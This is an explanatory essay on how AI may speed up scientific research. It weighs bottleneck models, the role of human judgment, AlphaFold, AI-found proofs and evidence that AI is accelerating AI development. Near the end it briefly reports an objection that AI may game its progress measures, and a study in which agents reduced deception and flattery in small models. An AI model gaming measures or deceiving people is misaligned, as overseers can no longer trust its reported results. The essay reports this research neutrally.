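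In another 2026 paper Jones considered unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which makes up roughly a third of GDP. Output would rise by only 50 percent:

1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

A carpenter who spends one day designing a shed and two days building it finishes a shed every three days. An AI that designed sheds twice as fast as the carpenter would raise output by 20 percent, and one that was ten times as fast would raise it by 43 percent. Further speed would add little. Even instant designs would raise output by only 50 percent, because the carpenter would still need two days to build each shed.

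The limit depends on how strongly tasks complement one another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 when tasks are weak links. Korinek and colleagues assume 0.5 but report estimates both below and above 1. If the elasticity is above 1, people can shift toward whatever AI does cheaply, and the limit disappears.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay on Jones and Tonetti's model, objects instead that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks, although companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The essay also suggests that AI could raise φ by helping scientists retrieve and recombine earlier work, and λ by helping them direct their efforts. The point about φ is close to McHale's and shows how his mechanism could weaken Jones and Tonetti's result. The essay doesn't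 estimate how large either change would be.

In 2025, Benjamin Jones applied the idea of bottlenecks to research and development. If every task in a project has to be done, the tasks AI can't do limit how much it can speed up the project. An AI that instantly did half the work would at most double the pace of research.

### Whether McHale's formula accommodates both views

Agrawal and colleagues say that their model in *AI in Science* accommodates the views of both Acemoglu and Charles Jones. They share Jones's expectation that AI will change how ideas are produced, and Acemoglu's emphasis on human judgment and the bottlenecks that slow the use of any new technology. They add that Jones's work on weak links brings him closer to their position.

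Their formula, ω = αβγδ, is a product, so it lacks the ceiling that weak links impose. The table compares it with a weak-links version in which each of the four stages initially takes a quarter of the researchers' time.

| Improvement at one stage | Total gain, product formula | Total gain, weak links |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 1.14 times |
| 5 times | 5 times | 1.25 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 1.33 times |
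| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.33 times |

The product does reflect bottlenecks in the sense that a slow laboratory lowers research productivity, and discovery stops if any stage stops completely. Some stages also have their own limits. The chance that a design succeeds, γ, can't exceed 1, so if it starts at 5 percent, better prediction can raise research productivity at most twentyfold, however long a test takes.

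The formula also cannot match Acemoglu's numbers unless AI barely affects research. Suppose growth starts at 2 percent and AI raises ω immediately. For GDP to be within 0.9 percent of its previous path after ten years, ω could rise by no more than about 4.5 percent. If AI doubled ω, GDP would be 21 percent above that path by then.

Acemoglu and the more optimistic Jones could both be right if AI did little for research in its first decade and much more once laboratories had removed the bottlenecks. Nothing in the formula would cause such a delay, but one would arise if weak links replaced the product. In the four-stage example, better designs could then raise research productivity by at most a third until testing or another stage also sped up.

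## Whether AI will assist researchers or replace them

McHale's models assume that people will keep doing research, with AI as their tool. Agrawal and colleagues defend this assumption in *AI in Science*. They accept that AI may replace scientists in some tasks, but expect that at least some stages of research will still need human judgment. They define judgment as the ability to discern and evaluate the practical and moral significance of actual and possible states of the world. A scientist uses it to decide whether an odd result deserves a year's work, or whether a drug's benefits outweigh its side effects.

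### Where judgment enters

Scientists first need judgment when they choose a question. The chapter's example is a study by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan of how American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. A defendant's appearance strongly predicted the decision, but nobody knew which features mattered. An algorithm altered mug shots to make release more likely, and people who compared the original and altered pictures noticed differences in how well-groomed the defendants looked and how full their faces were. By describing these differences, they turned the pattern the algorithm had found into a hypothesis that researchers could test.

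The next step is for the researcher to explain the finding. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this abduction. If a hypothesis would, if true, make a surprising fact unsurprising, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Countless hypotheses could fit, so the researcher has to guess which ones are worth pursuing. Agrawal and colleagues think people rely here on tacit knowledge, which they have but can't put into words. Programmers could never write such knowledge into a computer as rules, but the economists concede that an AI that learns from data might acquire it.

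Scientists also need judgment to choose among designs, for example when the most effective molecule is also the most toxic, and to interpret tests. Biologists had to learn to tell real structures under a microscope from marks left by preparing the slide. Scientists who use AI to find patterns similarly have to tell real patterns from spurious ones.

The three economists expect judgment across the full range of scientific tasks to remain hard for AI for about ten years, especially where data are sparse, though they do not rule out that AI will eventually acquire it. They give no estimate to support the ten years, and one of their own examples suggests a shorter period. In the ARC puzzles, which they call a quintessential case of abduction, the solver has to guess a rule from a few colored grids. Leading models solved about 9 percent of them in early 2024, and one system solved 87.5 percent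 by the end of that year. On a harder set introduced in 2025, the best score rose from a few percent to 54 percent by January 2026, compared with 60 percent for an individual person. Agrawal and colleagues expect the gap to narrow further but to persist across the wide range of things people judge well.

### AI experts and ordinary scientists

If AI remains a tool, its value depends on how many scientists can use it. Agrawal and colleagues built a model of this in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* and applied it to science in the chapter. Research consists of many tasks, and AI is usable in a share t of them. AI experts, who know both their field and the tools, do those tasks. Ordinary scientists do the rest. If x is the share of scientists who are AI experts, each scientist's output of new ideas, on average, is proportional to

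B · (x/t)^t · ((1−x)/(1−t))^(1−t)

B measures how good each group is at its tasks, and the two fractions measure how heavily those tasks are staffed. If 20 percent of scientists are experts and AI is usable in 40 percent of tasks, x/t is one half, so the tasks where AI is usable have half as many people as the average task.

Suppose an expert with AI is three times as productive as an ordinary scientist at the same task, and AI spreads from 30 to 40 percent of tasks. Output rises by 3 percent if experts make up 20 percent of scientists, and by 9 percent if they make up 30 percent. The gain is smaller when experts are scarce because each new task draws them away from other tasks where they are also valuable.

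Inequality is also lower when there are more experts. With experts at 20 percent, their pay rises from 1.7 to 2.7 times that of ordinary scientists as AI spreads. With experts at 30 percent, the two groups start with equal pay and the experts end up earning 1.6 times as much.

A second model in the same paper assumes that everyone can use AI but that people differ in their other skills. Productivity then falls when any task has too few people. If a project has two equally important tasks with 10 researchers on each, its output is the geometric mean of the two numbers, which is 10. With 18 researchers on one task and 2 on the other, output is 6. An AI tool can therefore lose some of its benefit if it draws chemists into designing materials and leaves too few to make them.

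Some evidence suggests that scientists are slow to use the best tools. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Trišović and others, who found that the median model that scientists adopted in 2024 was 26 times smaller than the median model released that year. Lack of expertise could explain this, but so could the cost of computing. Neither economic model can predict whether AI will replace scientists, because both assume that a person does every task.

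### When the theory is inside the machine

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) considered a more radical possibility in *Abduction, Judgment, and Algorithms*, a comment that EconPapers lists among McHale's works. The economists they were answering thank McHale by name as their discussant.

Those economists, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), compare AI to electricity in *Science in the Age of Algorithms*. Electricity did little for factories until owners stopped arranging machines around a steam engine and redesigned the whole floor. They expect AI to change the "factory floor of science" in the same way, with algorithms taking on work that scientists now do in their heads, such as coming up with new ideas and sensing which theories matter.

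In their reply, Agrawal and colleagues say it would be foolhardy to dismiss this possibility, given how fast AI is improving. They doubt that it is close, because current models often predict well without capturing the causes of what they predict. They also ask whether it is desirable. An AI might hold a complete theory of some disease while scientists understood only fragments of it, and nobody knows how that would affect the pace or direction of research. Some economists call a good tool a "bicycle for the mind", but Agrawal and colleagues suggest that such an AI might be closer to a self-driving bicycle, and that scientists might not be immune from automation.

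The comment makes their position easier to place. Augmentation is their working assumption for the next decade, and they are unsure what comes afterwards.

### Laboratory science so far

The best support for that assumption comes from laboratories. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold did not stop scientists from determining protein structures by experiment. According to the NBER summary, scientists also did not shift much toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts poorly, a shift one would expect if it had replaced them on the easier ones.

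Researchers used AlphaFold's predictions in their experiments. To convert X-ray measurements of a crystal into a three-dimensional structure, scientists often start with an approximate model. For proteins with no similar known structure, the share of projects that started with such a model rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold. By the end of 2024, more than half of the structures for these proteins relied on a starting model derived from AlphaFold.

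Hill and Stein's study covers about 570,000 proteins, only 8 percent of which had a structure from experiments before AlphaFold. They compared those proteins with the rest from 2017 to 2024 to estimate how basic research shifted. Cavalli (2024), whom Agrawal and colleagues cite, found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret AlphaFold's output.

AI has taken over part of the design stage in this field, while people still do the testing. But AlphaFold performs one task, and the data end before AI agents could plan and run long projects. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when one step becomes much easier than of what a more general AI would do.

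Evidence from publications covers more of science but is harder to interpret. The chapter reports a study by Hao and colleagues (2026) of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2024. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Yet research that used AI covered a range of topics 4.6 percent narrower, and there was 22 percent less engagement among the papers that built on it.

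These are associations, and scientists who adopt new tools early may be more productive anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues (2026), also cited in the chapter, studied language model adoption between 2018 and 2024 and found much smaller increases, of 36 to 60 percent depending on where researchers posted their papers. They also found that AI users drew on a more diverse literature, which fits poorly with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues report. Both studies count papers, and language models make papers easier to write whether or not the papers contain a new idea.

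If the narrowing is real, it matters most for the first stage of research. AI is most useful where data are plentiful, so scientists may be drifting toward questions with plenty of data and neglecting others.

### Who designs a proof

Mathematics has changed much more. In March 2026, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that the researcher must still be the "primary architect" of a proof, using intuition to guide AI through an enormous number of possible arguments. Two results from later that year are directly relevant to this claim.

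In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. Credit for the method is disputed. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started with some human guidance.

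The November result is a clearer test. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. As Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Researchers have little reason to give away credit for a famous result, so their account is strong evidence that the main ideas came from AI.

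The chapter's claim therefore no longer holds as a general rule. The chapter divides mathematics into choosing a conjecture, finding an idea for the proof, designing the proof and verifying it. In the November case, AI supplied the main ideas. In the September case, AI also worked out the proof, and software verified it. People had chosen both problems long before.

AI can also take over mathematics unusually easily, because a proof needs no physical test. An agent can try an argument, have a computer check it, and try again within minutes. A chemist still has to make a promising molecule, and a clinical trial takes years. The proofs show that AI can come up with ideas and designs that experts had failed to find, but they give little indication of how much faster a drug would reach patients.

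### AI research on AI

AI research is closer to mathematics in this respect, because most of its experiments run on computers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel begins with an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept is often worth more to them than a list of settled conjectures, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training method works. An AI that persistently tried ideas from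 neighboring fields would be very valuable to these companies even if it never produced a theory.

This also challenges McHale's view of judgment. If the goal is clear and a computer can measure progress toward it, persistent search may do much of what scientists now do by intuition.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers Cindy Wu's objection that the hard part is choosing a measure that an AI can't game. Patel suggests several, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Neither directly measures the quality of a research plan, but AI companies already rely on the first.

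The most detailed evidence of a speedup comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

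METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labor here includes the work of AI researchers. Doubling labor alone raises progress by 46 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles progress. A company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them more computing power. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

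The formula assumes that labor can partly make up for a shortage of computing power, but this is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labor and computing power are strong substitutes, so a large number of AI researchers could speed up progress on existing chips. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, they are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution near zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

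Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether AI progress is already speeding itself up. They measured AI's abilities with an index that combines many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point rise in the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain since coding agents arrived is 9 percent per point, though it has been rising. They also warn that AI could become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other work, in which case faster progress at AI companies would do less for the rest of the economy.

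Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better AI researchers could keep accelerating progress for long with a fixed supply of computing power and data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening within three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, four years after McHale's ten-year horizon ends. McHale's assumption could hold under Erdil's forecast but not under Patel's.

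### Tests of judgment itself

Two studies from August 2026 come closer to testing judgment in research. Both concern AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as researchers at Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery, in small AI models. Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each behavior was measurable, so the agents could tell whether a method had worked.

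Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, removed that advantage. They showed AI models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers estimated that people would score 77 percent. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models, which scored near or below chance. These models were better than their predecessors at many other things, so general progress in AI had not improved this kind of judgment.

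The test has only 92 pairs, so a score of 60 percent is hard to distinguish from guessing. It also measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will succeed. Even so, it is stronger support for McHale's view about choosing questions than the proofs are for his view about designing answers. When a computer can check the result, AI can now find ideas and methods that experts missed, but there is much less evidence that it can decide what is worth working on. The agents in the study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues did not have to choose a problem, because they started with a list of ten.
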